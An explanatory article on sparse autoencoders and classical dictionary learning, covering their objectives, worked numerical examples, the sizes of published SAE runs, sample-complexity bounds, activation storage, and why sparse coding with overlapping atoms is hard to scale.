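# Why classical dictionary learning is hard to scale to the billions of activations used to train sparse autoencoders

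## What dictionary learning is and how a sparse autoencoder does it

Dictionary learning is a family of methods that take a large collection of vectors and search for a list of directions, called the dictionary, such that each vector is close to a weighted sum of a few of those directions. Researchers in vision and signal processing developed the idea in the 1990s, using small patches of photographs as the vectors. Since about 2022, interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained neural networks, have applied it to language models. A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it represents each token as a list of numbers called an activation. These activations are the vectors that interpretability researchers want to decompose.

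Most interpretability researchers who use dictionary learning train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small neural network with one hidden layer, instead of using the older algorithms from signal processing. The two approaches start from nearly the same equations.

### The model, and why it has more atoms than dimensions

Write $x$ for an activation with $d$ entries. A dictionary is a matrix $D$ with $d$ rows and $m$ columns. Each column $d_j$ is an atom, a vector of length one that marks a direction in activation space. The model is

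$$x \approx Da = a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + \dots + a_m d_m, \qquad \text{with at most } k \text{ of the } a_j \text{ nonzero.}$$

The list $a$ is the sparse code of $x$, and it records which atoms make up the activation and how strongly. *Online Learning for Matrix Factorization and Sparse Coding* (Mairal, Bach and colleagues, 2009) gives 200 atoms and about ten nonzero entries in each patch's code as typical for image patches of ten by ten pixels. Notation varies between papers, and this one uses $m$ for the dimension and $k$ for the number of atoms.

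A dictionary with $m$ greater than $d$ is overcomplete, and the usual reason for wanting one for language models is the superposition hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction. A feature here is a property that the model represents. Individual neurons are hard to interpret as features because many respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, so with more features than that, some directions must overlap, and a reading along one picks up some of the others. Sparsity keeps this interference tolerable because few features are present on any one token. *Feature Superposition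 in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) gives the smallest case, in which two features are stored in a single dimension. As the features become rarer, a decoder with a simple nonlinearity recovers both almost perfectly, while every purely linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

Neurons that respond to several features are weaker evidence for superposition than they may seem. Shi and colleagues point out that a network could produce such neurons by storing its features along perpendicular directions that don't line up with the neurons. Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether models consist of features in any fundamental sense. An atom is a column of a matrix fitted to data, and it may or may not match a feature.

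### The objective and the two alternating steps

Learning the dictionary means choosing $D$ and the codes of all $N$ activations at once. Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), in *K-SVD*, minimise the total squared error under a hard limit on the number of nonzeros:

$$\min_{D,\,a_1,\dots,a_N}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert x_i - D a_i \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert a_i \rVert_0 \le k \ \text{ and } \ \lVert d_j \rVert_2 = 1,$$

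where $a_i$ is now the whole code of activation $i$ and $\lVert a_i \rVert_0$ counts its nonzero entries. Mairal and colleagues replace the limit with a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, the L1 norm:

$$\min_{D,\,a_1,\dots,a_N}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left( \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x_i - D a_i \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert a_i \rVert_1 \right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert d_j \rVert_2 \le 1.$$

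A larger $\lambda$ generally gives sparser codes, though no formula converts $\lambda$ into a value of $k$. Using the same rule to set $\lambda$, Mairal and colleagues got about 10 nonzeros per patch on one set of images and about 40 on two others.

The constraint on the atoms' length is needed because otherwise one could double every atom and halve every coefficient, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Repeating this would drive the penalty toward zero. Capping the length at one is enough, because if an atom in use were shorter, lengthening it and shrinking its coefficients to match would lower the objective. At the optimum, every atom in use therefore has length one.

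The penalised objective is convex in the codes when $D$ is fixed, and convex in $D$ when the codes are fixed. (A convex function never rises above the straight line between two of its points, so a search cannot get stuck in a false minimum.) It is not convex in both together, as a one-dimensional example shows. Suppose the activation is $x = 1$, with one atom $d$ and one coefficient $a$, and ignore the penalty, so that the error is $(1 - da)^2$. The pairs $d = 1, a = 1$ and $d = -1, a = -1$ both give zero error, but their midpoint, $d = 0, a = 0$, gives an error of 1. The full problem has many such equivalent solutions, because flipping the sign of an atom and its coefficients, or reordering the atoms and their coefficients together, leaves the objective unchanged.

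Classical methods therefore alternate between two steps. The sparse coding step holds $D$ fixed and finds a code for each activation, which splits into $N$ separate problems. The dictionary update step holds the codes fixed and improves $D$. K-means clustering is the special case in which each code has exactly one nonzero coefficient, equal to 1. The coding step then assigns each point to its nearest centre, and the update step moves each centre to the mean of its points.

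If each step finds the true optimum of its own half, neither can raise the objective, so the error falls until it settles. That condition is difficult to meet in the version with a hard limit, because finding the best code with at most $k$ nonzeros is NP-hard, meaning that no known method stays fast in the worst case as the problem grows. Practical solvers therefore approximate. Aharon and colleagues acknowledge that convergence is then no longer guaranteed, though all of their own runs converged. According to Mairal and colleagues, computing the codes also takes up most of the computation in each iteration of this kind of alternation.

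### A small example

Suppose $d = 2$ and there are three atoms, $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$. Each has length one, and $d_3$ overlaps with the other two. The activation to decompose is $x = (1.2, 1.6)$.

With three unknowns and two equations, infinitely many codes reproduce $x$ exactly, and they all have the form $(1.2 - 0.6t,\ 1.6 - 0.8t,\ t)$. At $t = 0$ the code is $(1.2, 1.6, 0)$, which just restates the two coordinates and has an L1 norm of 2.8. At $t = 2$ it is $(0, 0, 2)$, which uses only $d_3$. This is the only exact code with a single nonzero, and it also has the smallest L1 norm, 2. The hard limit and the penalty therefore both select it, and if the model had stored a feature along $d_3$ with strength 2, both would have found it. However, the penalty also makes the coefficient slightly too small, an effect called shrinkage. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the minimum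 of the penalised objective is at $(0, 0, 1.9)$, because lowering the coefficient slightly reduces the penalty more than it increases the error.

The inner products of $x$ with the atoms measure how far $x$ points along each one, but they don't give the code. Here they are 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, all nonzero because every atom overlaps with $x$. Used as coefficients, they would rebuild the vector $(2.4, 3.2)$, which is twice the activation. A solver avoids this double counting by comparing the atoms with one another. Two units of $d_3$ already reconstruct $x$, so the solver sets the coefficients of $d_1$ and $d_2$ to zero.

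### The sparse autoencoder

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input after passing it through an intermediate layer. In a sparse autoencoder the intermediate layer has $m$ units, usually many more than $d$, and only a few of them are nonzero for any one input. The version of Bricken and colleagues, in the notation used above, is

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W(x - b) + c\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b + Da, \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_j a_j .$$

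The encoder multiplies the activation by an $m$ by $d$ matrix $W$, adds a vector $c$ with one offset per unit, and applies the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder's weight matrix $D$ is the dictionary, and its columns are the atoms. The decoder also adds a constant vector $b$ to every reconstruction. Since ReLU leaves no negative coefficients, the last term of the loss is again the L1 norm.

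Later versions enforce sparsity differently. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) multiplies each coefficient in the penalty by the length of its atom, so lengthening an atom no longer lowers the penalty and the constraint on length is unnecessary. The TopK version computes $a = \mathrm{TopK}(Wx + c)$, which keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. It needs no penalty, so its loss is the squared error alone. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), which applies SAEs to reasoning in language models, uses TopK to avoid shrinkage.

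In the example, suppose that $W = D^\top$ and $b = 0$, so the raw scores are 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. An offset of $-1.6$ on every unit sets the coefficients of $d_1$ and $d_2$ to zero, but it also cuts the coefficient of $d_3$ to 0.4. TopK with $k = 1$ returns $(0, 0, 2)$, which is correct. Training can choose a different $W$, and usually has to, but the encoder still computes each score from the activation in one pass, without checking how much of the activation the other atoms already account for.

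| | Classical dictionary learning | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | $Da$ | $Da + b$ |
| Dictionary | $D$, with atoms of limited length | decoder weights $D$, with atoms of length one or a penalty that allows for length |
| Code | solution of a separate problem for each activation | output of one matrix product followed by ReLU or TopK |
| Sign of coefficients | usually either | positive or zero with ReLU |
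| Control of sparsity | limit $k$ or L1 penalty | TopK or L1 penalty |
| Training | alternation of coding and dictionary update | gradient descent on encoder and decoder together |

The most important difference between classical dictionary learning and an SAE is how they compute the code, the sparse coefficients that represent an activation. The classical objective treats each code as an unknown, and a solver finds it by repeated computation with the dictionary. This is called iterative inference. In an SAE, the only unknowns are the network's weights, and the encoder predicts the code. This is called amortised inference, because the encoder is trained once and then encodes each activation with little compute. However, the encoder can only produce codes that one matrix product and a threshold can express. For a given dictionary and the same penalised loss, the best nonnegative codes are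 always at least as good as the encoder's. This difference in loss is called the amortisation gap, and its size has to be measured experimentally.

### From image patches to language models

The modern form of the problem comes from neuroscience. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, Olshausen and Field (1996) tried to explain why cells in the visual cortex respond to small, oriented patterns. They fitted 192 atoms to patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs, solving for the codes of each patch and adjusting the dictionary slightly after every hundred patches. After about 400,000 patch presentations, the atoms resembled the patterns the cells respond to. In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, Olshausen and Field (1997) studied dictionaries with more atoms than the data have effective dimensions.

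Better algorithms then came from signal processing. The method of optimal directions, from 1999, uses one formula to compute the best dictionary for fixed codes. Kjersti Engan, who developed it, used approximate solvers for the coding step because she considered optimal codes out of reach. The formula requires inverting an $m$ by $m$ matrix, which Aharon and colleagues judged "nearly impractical" for very large dictionaries. Their K-SVD, published in 2006, updates one atom at a time, together with the coefficients that use it. In their image experiments, they trained 441 atoms on 11,000 patches of faces, with at most ten nonzero coefficients per patch.

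All of these batch methods go through the whole training set at each iteration. *Online dictionary learning for sparse coding* (Mairal, Bach and colleagues, 2009) introduced an online method that takes the data in small batches and, according to the paper, "scales up gracefully to large datasets with millions of training samples". Mairal and colleagues supported this claim in a longer account of the method, where they learned 256 atoms from about seven million colour patches of a single damaged photograph in roughly eight minutes on an eight-core machine.

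Sparse autoencoders developed alongside this work, also on images. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) traces them to papers by Coates and Ng in 2011 and by Makhzani and Frey in 2014, whose networks learned to pick out edges and similar patterns. Their move to language models began in 2022, after *Toy Models of Superposition*, by Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, named dictionary learning as one way to undo superposition. Sharkey and colleagues soon tried an SAE for this purpose. In September 2023, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) presented the approach as scalable and as needing far less compute than training the language model itself. In October, Bricken and colleagues, also at Anthropic, reported training SAEs with 512 to 131,072 atoms on 8 billion activations from a one-layer model with 512 neurons. In May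 2024, Templeton and colleagues reported an SAE with 33,554,432 atoms for Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. A month later, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reported SAEs for GPT-4. Its comparisons on the much smaller GPT-2 included training runs of six epochs of 6.4 billion tokens.

Researchers had already designed a method for data too large for older algorithms and advertised it for millions of samples. For billions of activations, Bricken and colleagues tried several classical methods but chose the autoencoder, partly because it scales readily to very large datasets. Their 8 billion activations are more than a thousand times the seven million patches of the damaged photograph. But the number of samples cannot be the whole explanation, because the training time of both an SAE and a classical method that takes its data in small batches should grow only in proportion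 to the data. Dictionaries have also grown since the 2009 image experiments, where the largest had 1,024 atoms, so the explanation must include the computation needed for each activation and how it increases with $m$.

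## How many activations and how many atoms the job involves

The amount of computation in a dictionary learning run depends mostly on four numbers: the length $d$ of each activation, the number of atoms $m$, the number of nonzeros per code $k$, and the number of activations $N$. Between the image experiments of 2009 and the language model runs of 2024, the largest dictionaries grew by a factor of about 33,000 and the largest training sets by a factor of about 40,000.

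### Sizes of real runs

The best-documented large runs are open ones from Google DeepMind. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 language models in *Gemma Scope*, along with the number of training tokens for each. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) did similar work in *Gemma Scope 2* on five sizes of the newer Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Academic runs are often much smaller. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) includes SAEs trained on about 50 million activations from Gemma 2 2B, the smallest Gemma 2 model.

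| Run | Data | $d$ | $m$ | $N$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mairal and colleagues, 2009 | image patches | a few hundred at most | up to 1,024 | 1 million |
| Bricken and colleagues, 2023 | one-layer language model | 512 | 512 to 131,072 | 8 billion |
| Templeton and colleagues, 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet, middle layer | – | 1,048,576 to 33,554,432 | – |
| *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, 2024 | GPT-4, one layer | – | 16 million | 40 billion |
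| Lieberum and colleagues, 2024 | Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 2,304 | 16,384 to 1,048,576 | 4 to 16 billion |
| McDougall and colleagues, 2025 | Gemma 3, all sizes | varies | about 16,000 to 1 million | – |
| *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, 2026 | Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 2,304 | 16,384 and more | 50 million |

Dashes mark missing figures. Anthropic, for example, withheld the size of Claude 3 Sonnet for safety and competitive reasons.

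Dictionaries have not kept growing since 2024, at least in public releases. Gemma Scope 2 stops at about a million atoms, and the SAEs for the 8-billion-parameter model in Qwen Scope, a 2026 release, have 65,536 atoms each, according to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). The largest Claude dictionary has 34 million. The work has grown in breadth instead. According to Google DeepMind (2025), Gemma Scope 2 took about 110 petabytes of storage and has over a trillion trained parameters in total. For some of its dictionaries, McDougall and colleagues concatenated the activations of four layers and decomposed them together, which makes each input longer.

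The main reason to want a large $m$ is that large models seem to represent a great many features, most of them rare. Templeton and colleagues found that the rarer a concept is, the larger a dictionary tends to have to be before one of its atoms represents that concept. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* compared models of different sizes from the GPT-4 family with $k$ fixed at 32, and the larger models needed more atoms to reach the same reconstruction error.

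One of the Gemma Scope settings makes a good worked example. It is the SAE with 131,072 atoms for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, which Lieberum and colleagues trained on 8 billion tokens. Their SAEs let the number of nonzeros vary from token to token, so the example needs a fixed value. One of the smaller dictionaries they released for the same layer has an average of about 41, and 40 is a convenient round number. The worked example is therefore

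$$d = 2{,}304, \qquad m = 131{,}072, \qquad k = 40, \qquad N = 8 \text{ billion}.$$

### Why so many activations

Each atom in the example is used in $Nk/m$ codes on average, or about 2.4 million, which should be far more than needed to estimate one direction. Even 2.6 million activations would give the average atom about 800 uses. But features differ enormously in how often they occur, so the average is misleading.

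A feature that fires once in 10 million tokens appears about 800 times in 8 billion tokens and about five times in 50 million. In 2.6 million tokens, which is more data than Mairal and colleagues had in their 2009 comparison, its expected number of appearances is 0.26, and there is a 77 percent chance that it never appears. No algorithm can learn an atom for a feature that is absent from the data, however good its codes are.

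Bricken and colleagues gave this as their reason for using large datasets. They also observed that training on more data made the features "sharper" and more interpretable, though they judged this by eye and said they had no satisfactory measure of quality to use instead. Their other evidence is the density of each atom, meaning the fraction of tokens on which its coefficient is nonzero. As they increased the number of atoms, they kept finding more features and rarer ones, so they concluded that they had not found all the features of even a one-layer model.

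Their density data also weaken the argument for large $N$ at the lowest densities. In one of their runs, the atoms formed two clusters, one around a density of $10^{-5}$ and one around $10^{-7}$, or once in 10 million tokens. Almost all of the atoms in the more frequent cluster were interpretable, but almost none in the rarer one were, and Bricken and colleagues judged the rarer cluster to be an artefact of SAE training. A density of $10^{-5}$ makes a better case for large $N$. A feature that common appears 80,000 times in 8 billion tokens but only 26 times in 2.6 million, and 26 noisy examples are few for estimating a direction with 2,304 entries. A model much larger than theirs, with far more knowledge of unusual subjects, may well have real features at $10^{-7}$ and below.

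Bricken and colleagues expected the problem to get worse with scale. In their example, an SAE with a hundred atoms per dimension for a layer of 10,000 neurons would have a million atoms and about 20 billion parameters. If many of its features were rare, it might need a substantial fraction of the language model's training text, and training it could then take more compute than training the model.

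The amount of data an SAE needs to converge is easier to measure. The runs in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, with dictionaries of 2,048 to 65,536 atoms, needed between 0.6 and 7.9 billion tokens, depending on dictionary size and learning rate. The number of tokens grew roughly as $m^{0.6}$ for GPT-2 small and $m^{0.65}$ for GPT-4, so a dictionary ten times larger needed four or five times as much data. Lieberum and colleagues also used more tokens for wider dictionaries. Their widest dictionaries have 64 times as many atoms as their narrowest and got four times as many tokens.

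This trend can't continue indefinitely. If $N$ grows more slowly than $m$ while $k$ stays fixed, the number of activations per atom shrinks toward zero and eventually becomes too small to learn from. The 16-million-atom run on GPT-4 also did not converge, despite its 40 billion tokens, because OpenAI's researchers did not have enough compute. Even a converged SAE can lack atoms for many rare features, because convergence only means that the loss has nearly stopped improving, and a feature that appears on one token in 10 million contributes almost nothing to the average loss.

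Smaller samples may be enough for some purposes. In *DB-KSVD*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2026) fitted a classical method to millions of samples and reported results competitive with SAEs on standard benchmarks.

### A lower bound from theory

A mathematical result gives a different growth rate, in which the required number of samples increases with the square of the number of atoms. Jung, Eldar and Görtz (2015), in *On the Minimax Risk of Dictionary Learning*, derived a limit that applies to every learning algorithm, regardless of how much computation it uses. They assume that a true dictionary $D$ exists and that each data vector is $x = Da + n$, where $a$ is a sparse code and $n$ is noise. The quantity they bound is the minimax risk, which is the error that the best possible algorithm makes on the dictionary that is hardest for it. The error here is the squared distance between the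 true and the estimated atoms, added up over all $m$ atoms. When $N$ is large enough, the result has the form

$$\text{total squared error} \ \ge\ c\,\frac{m^2}{N \cdot \mathrm{SNR}},$$

where SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, is the average energy of $Da$ divided by the average energy of the noise, and $c$ is a constant smaller than 1/1,000. To hold the total error fixed at a given SNR, one has to increase $N$ in proportion to $m^2$.

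A rough calculation shows where the square comes from. Suppose someone knew all the codes and only had to estimate the atoms. Only the $Nk/m$ activations that use a given atom carry information about it, so doubling the number of atoms halves the data for each. Averaging the noise over those activations leaves a squared error of about $m/(N \cdot \mathrm{SNR})$ in each atom. The total squared error over all $m$ atoms is then about $m^2/(N \cdot \mathrm{SNR})$.

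The bound rests on several assumptions:

- Every set of $k$ atoms is equally likely to make up a code.
- The nonzero coefficients are independent, with mean zero and the same variance.
- The noise is Gaussian, with the same known variance in every direction.
- The dictionary roughly preserves the lengths of sparse codes: multiplying any code with at most $k$ nonzeros by $D$ changes its squared length by no more than half.
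- The true dictionary lies within a known distance of a known reference dictionary.

The last assumption makes learning easier, so the bound also holds without it. Valentin and colleagues, who cite the result as a reason to scale up K-SVD, say it also requires Gaussian coefficients. In the original paper, Gaussian coefficients are needed only for a separate bound for very noisy data, not for the $m^2$ bound.

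For language models, the assumption that atoms are equally likely matters most. In Jung and colleagues' setting, every atom occurs with frequency $k/m$, so there are no rare features. They also cite an older requirement that each atom appear in the data at least once, which under equal frequencies takes on the order of $(m/k)\log m$ samples, or about 39,000 activations in the worked example. A single real feature that fires once in 10 million tokens raises that requirement to tens of millions. The bound therefore doesn't account for rare features, which are the main practical reason for using billions of tokens.

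The $m^2$ scaling of the required $N$ also depends on measuring the total error across all atoms. A researcher who inspects atoms one at a time cares about the error in a typical atom. The bound on the average error per atom is $m$ times smaller, so the required $N$ is proportional to $m$.

The bound looks even weaker once we put numbers into the formula. With $m = 131{,}072$, only 2.6 million activations and an SNR of 1, the lower bound on the total squared error is below 7. Two unrelated unit vectors are at a squared distance of about 2, so this is roughly the error from getting three atoms completely wrong and the other 131,069 exactly right. An SNR of 1 is probably pessimistic. The SAEs of Templeton and colleagues explained at least 65 percent of the variance, which corresponds to an SNR of nearly 2 if all the rest is noise. The bound does not rule out learning an excellent dictionary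 from a few million activations, and it does not support the specific figure of 8 billion.

Guaranteeing that a method will succeed takes many more activations. Jung and colleagues cite a proof that, for noisy data and an overcomplete dictionary, the L1-penalised objective has a local minimum close to the true dictionary once $N$ is of order $m^3 d$. For the worked example, ignoring constants, that is about $5 \times 10^{18}$ activations, more than 600 million times as many as Lieberum and colleagues used. Some clustering methods are guaranteed to work with $N$ closer to $m^2$, but only for dictionaries whose atoms overlap little and for extremely sparse codes. The number of activations that theory shows to be sufficient is many orders of magnitude larger than the number it shows to be necessary, and only experiments can show where in that range language models fall.

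### Storing and shuffling the activations

An activation exists only while the language model is processing text, so anyone training a dictionary must either save the activations or run the model again each time. Lieberum and colleagues saved them as 32-bit numbers. For Gemma 2 9B, 8 billion activations from one place in the model took up about 100 tebibytes (a tebibyte is about 1.1 trillion bytes), and the whole project took up about 20 pebibytes (a pebibyte is 1,024 tebibytes). They calculated that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days typically costs at least ten times less than regenerating them once. Storage also let them retrain an SAE whenever they wanted, for instance with a different sparsity setting. Regeneration becomes more attractive if disk space is limited, if the disks are too slow, or if the researchers know every setting in advance and so won't need the data again.

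Supplying data fast enough is a problem because an SAE is so small that it finishes a training step quickly, and every step needs thousands of new vectors, each with thousands of entries. Training a single SAE for Gemma 2 9B without waiting for data required reading more than one gibibyte per second from disk. Lieberum and colleagues had servers read the data once and pass it to several training jobs at the same time. On eight of Google's TPU v3 chips, one batch of 4,096 activations took 45 milliseconds for an SAE with 131,072 atoms. At that rate, a pass through 8 billion activations takes about 24 hours, and a classical method has to compete with that.

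The order of the data also matters. Neighbouring tokens come from the same passage, so their activations have a lot in common. In a chemistry article, for example, the same few chemistry features fire repeatedly. SAE training estimates the direction of each update from one batch. A batch drawn from only a few passages represents the full dataset poorly, so the updates bias the dictionary toward the topics of those passages.

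Bricken and colleagues avoided this by running their model on 40 million separate contexts (passages that the model processes in one go), taking the activations for 250 tokens from each and shuffling them. Nearly every activation in a batch of 8,192 then came from a different context, whereas an unshuffled batch would have come from only about 33. They also found it important not to repeat data, and their SAEs seemed to have more unused atoms when they took too many tokens from each context.

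Fully shuffling tens of terabytes is awkward because the data do not fit in memory. Lieberum and colleagues shuffled within buckets of about a million activations, or about 9 gigabytes each in the worked example. They suspected that a perfect shuffle would make little difference but did not test this systematically.

Some activations are better left out of training. Lieberum and colleagues dropped activations from the markers for the start and end of a text and from the padding that fills up short passages. Qwen Scope also filters out unusually long activations. Squared error grows with the square of an activation's length, so a few very long ones can dominate the loss.

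### What the worked example takes up in memory

At 32-bit precision, each number takes four bytes. The raw activations in the example therefore need

$$8 \times 10^9 \times 2{,}304 \times 4 \text{ bytes} \approx 74 \text{ terabytes}.$$

The codes are much smaller, since each has only 40 nonzeros. One has to store the value of each nonzero and the index of its atom, at four bytes apiece, which comes to

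$$8 \times 10^9 \times 40 \times 8 \text{ bytes} \approx 2.6 \text{ terabytes}.$$

Storing the zeros as well would take about 4.2 petabytes. The dictionary has $2{,}304 \times 131{,}072$ entries, or about 300 million, and takes 1.2 gigabytes, so it fits easily on one graphics processor.

These figures already make batch methods such as the original K-SVD hard to use. At one gibibyte per second, each full pass through the 74 terabytes takes about 19 hours, so reading the data for fifty iterations would take about 40 days. K-SVD also has to keep the codes between its two steps, and they take up 2.6 terabytes, far more than a graphics processor's memory can hold. SAE training avoids both problems by discarding each batch and its codes after one update. In the example, a batch of 4,096 activations takes up 38 megabytes, whether $N$ is a million or 8 billion. The online method of Mairal and colleagues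 has the same advantage.

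## Computing a sparse code for each activation

Discarding each batch after one update keeps memory use small, but a classical method still has to solve for every code in the batch. Solving for a code repeats matrix products about as large as the single one in an SAE's encoder, sometimes hundreds of times per activation. Matching pursuit and its orthogonal variant build the code one atom at a time. LARS follows the solution of the L1-penalised problem as the penalty decreases. ISTA and FISTA adjust all the coefficients together in many small steps.

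### What NP-hardness implies

Natarajan proved in 1995 that it is NP-hard to find the code with the fewest nonzeros that reconstructs a vector to within a given error. The brute-force method fits coefficients for every possible set of 40 atoms, and the worked example has about $6 \times 10^{156}$ such sets. *NP-hardness of ℓ0 minimization problems* (Nguyen, Soussen and colleagues, 2019) shows that the problem is still NP-hard when the coefficients must be nonnegative, as they are in most SAEs.

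However, NP-hardness describes the worst case. *Greed is Good* (Tropp, 2004) notes that the result depends on allowing any dictionary. The problem is trivial for some dictionaries, such as those whose atoms are all perpendicular to one another. The best code with $k$ nonzeros then keeps the $k$ inner products between the activation and the atoms that are largest in magnitude. The theorem also doesn't establish how often a fast method finds the best code for activations from a real language model.

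Unless P = NP, no fast method finds the best code for every dictionary. Tropp adds that even approximating the best code is NP-hard when the dictionary is unrestricted. Any guarantee for a fast solver therefore has to assume something about the dictionary, and the simplest assumption is that no two atoms overlap much.

### When the sparsest code is unique

The three atoms of the earlier example, $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$, show what goes wrong when atoms overlap. The activation $x = (1, 1)$ has two equally sparse codes:

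$$(1,1) = d_1 + d_2 = 0.25\,d_1 + 1.25\,d_3.$$

Both codes use two atoms, have positive coefficients, and reconstruct $x$ exactly. If the model had stored two features along $d_1$ and $d_2$, each with strength 1, we could not tell from any measure of reconstruction or sparsity that the first code is the right one. The wrong code has the lower L1 norm, 1.5 against 2.

The coherence $\mu$ of a dictionary is the largest absolute inner product between two different atoms. Tropp proved that if an activation has an exact code with $k$ nonzeros and

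$$k < \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right),$$

then that code is the sparsest one, no other code is as sparse, and both orthogonal matching pursuit and L1 minimisation find it. Donoho and Elad (2003), in *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization*, had already studied uniqueness in general dictionaries, where earlier work covered only dictionaries made of two perpendicular bases. In the three-atom example $\mu$ is 0.8, so the condition requires $k < 1.125$ and covers only codes with a single atom. That is consistent with the ambiguity at $(1, 1)$.

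To derive this condition, suppose the true code has $k$ nonzeros, the largest of which is $A$. The inner product of $x$ with the atom that carries $A$ is at least $A - (k-1)\mu A$, because each of the other $k - 1$ atoms can reduce it by at most $\mu A$. The inner product of $x$ with an atom outside the code is at most $k\mu A$. A solver that picks the largest inner product therefore picks a correct atom whenever $1 - (k-1)\mu > k\mu$, which rearranges to the condition above.

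The worked example cannot meet this condition. Tropp gives a lower bound on the coherence of any dictionary,

$$\mu \ge \sqrt{\frac{m-d}{d(m-1)}},$$

and for $d = 2{,}304$ and $m = 131{,}072$ it comes to 0.0207. Even a perfectly arranged dictionary would satisfy the condition only up to $k = 24$, and the example has $k = 40$. Covering 40 nonzeros with this many atoms would take activations of about 6,000 dimensions. Learned dictionaries are much further from the ideal. Valentin and colleagues found that the dictionaries from their version of K-SVD contained a cluster of atoms with a near-duplicate, meaning another atom whose inner product with them was close to 1. With such pairs in the dictionary, the condition covers only codes with one nonzero.

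Codes can still be unambiguous when a dictionary fails the condition, because the condition assumes that every overlap is as large as the largest. *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009) gives a sharper criterion based on the spark, which is the smallest number of linearly dependent atoms. Any exact code with fewer than half that many nonzeros is the sparsest. For a dictionary of random Gaussian numbers the spark is $d + 1$, so in 2,304 dimensions every exact code with up to 1,152 nonzeros is the sparsest. Computing the spark is at least as hard as the sparse coding problem itself, so the criterion is of little use for checking a learned dictionary.

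Even when a sparse code is unique, a fast solver may not find it. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) cites the classical result that nonlinear solvers can recover a $k$-sparse code from on the order of $k \log(m/k)$ suitably random measurements. In the paper's simulations, recovery began to work at about twice $k \ln(m/k)$ dimensions, which is about 650 for the worked example, well below the available 2,304. When given the true dictionary, FISTA recovered the codes almost perfectly in tests with up to 10,000 atoms.

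So sparse coding should be feasible for a random dictionary of this size, despite the worst-case theorem. Real activations are harder to code because they are not exactly sparse and learned atoms are not random. When two atoms are nearly identical, a solver can choose either one with almost no effect on reconstruction error, but a researcher who interprets an activation by which atom fired may reach a different conclusion depending on that choice.

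### Matching pursuit and its orthogonal variant

Matching pursuit keeps a residual $r$, the part of the activation that the code does not yet explain. It starts with $r = x$ and an empty code, then repeats the following steps $k$ times:

$$c = D^\top r, \qquad j = \arg\max_i |c_i|, \qquad a_j \leftarrow a_j + c_j, \qquad r \leftarrow r - c_j d_j.$$

The vector $c$ holds the inner products of the residual with all $m$ atoms. Since the atoms have length one, $c_j$ is the coefficient for atom $j$ that reduces the error most. A solver for nonnegative codes picks the largest positive entry of $c$ instead of the entry with the largest absolute value.

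On $x = (1, 1)$, the inner products with $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ are 1, 1 and 1.4, so matching pursuit picks $d_3$ with coefficient 1.4. This leaves a residual of $(0.16, -0.12)$, so it next picks $d_1$ with coefficient 0.16. The reconstruction is now $(1, 1.12)$, which is slightly wrong because the coefficient of $d_3$ was right for $d_3$ alone but is too large once $d_1$ is included. A third step adds $d_2$ with coefficient $-0.12$, which makes the reconstruction exact but uses a third atom.

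Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) corrects this by refitting all the coefficients after every pick. If $S$ is the set of atoms chosen so far and $D_S$ contains their columns, the update is

$$a_S = (D_S^\top D_S)^{-1} D_S^\top x, \qquad r = x - D_S a_S.$$

On $(1, 1)$ the second step now gives $0.25\,d_1 + 1.25\,d_3$, which reconstructs the activation exactly with two atoms. After each refit the residual is perpendicular to every chosen atom, so OMP never picks the same atom twice. Plain matching pursuit can repeat an atom, in which case $k$ steps yield fewer than $k$ distinct atoms.

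Neither method ever drops an atom, so an early mistake stays in the code. Tropp shows that if the overlaps between any one atom and any $k$ others add up to at most one third, the error of OMP is at most $\sqrt{1 + 6k}$ times the smallest error that any $k$ atoms can achieve. For $k = 40$ that factor is 15.5, which is too loose to be useful. The assumption is also strict, since it would hold only up to $k = 16$ in a dictionary where every pair of atoms overlapped by the minimum of 0.0207. The case for greedy pursuit in this setting therefore depends on experiments.

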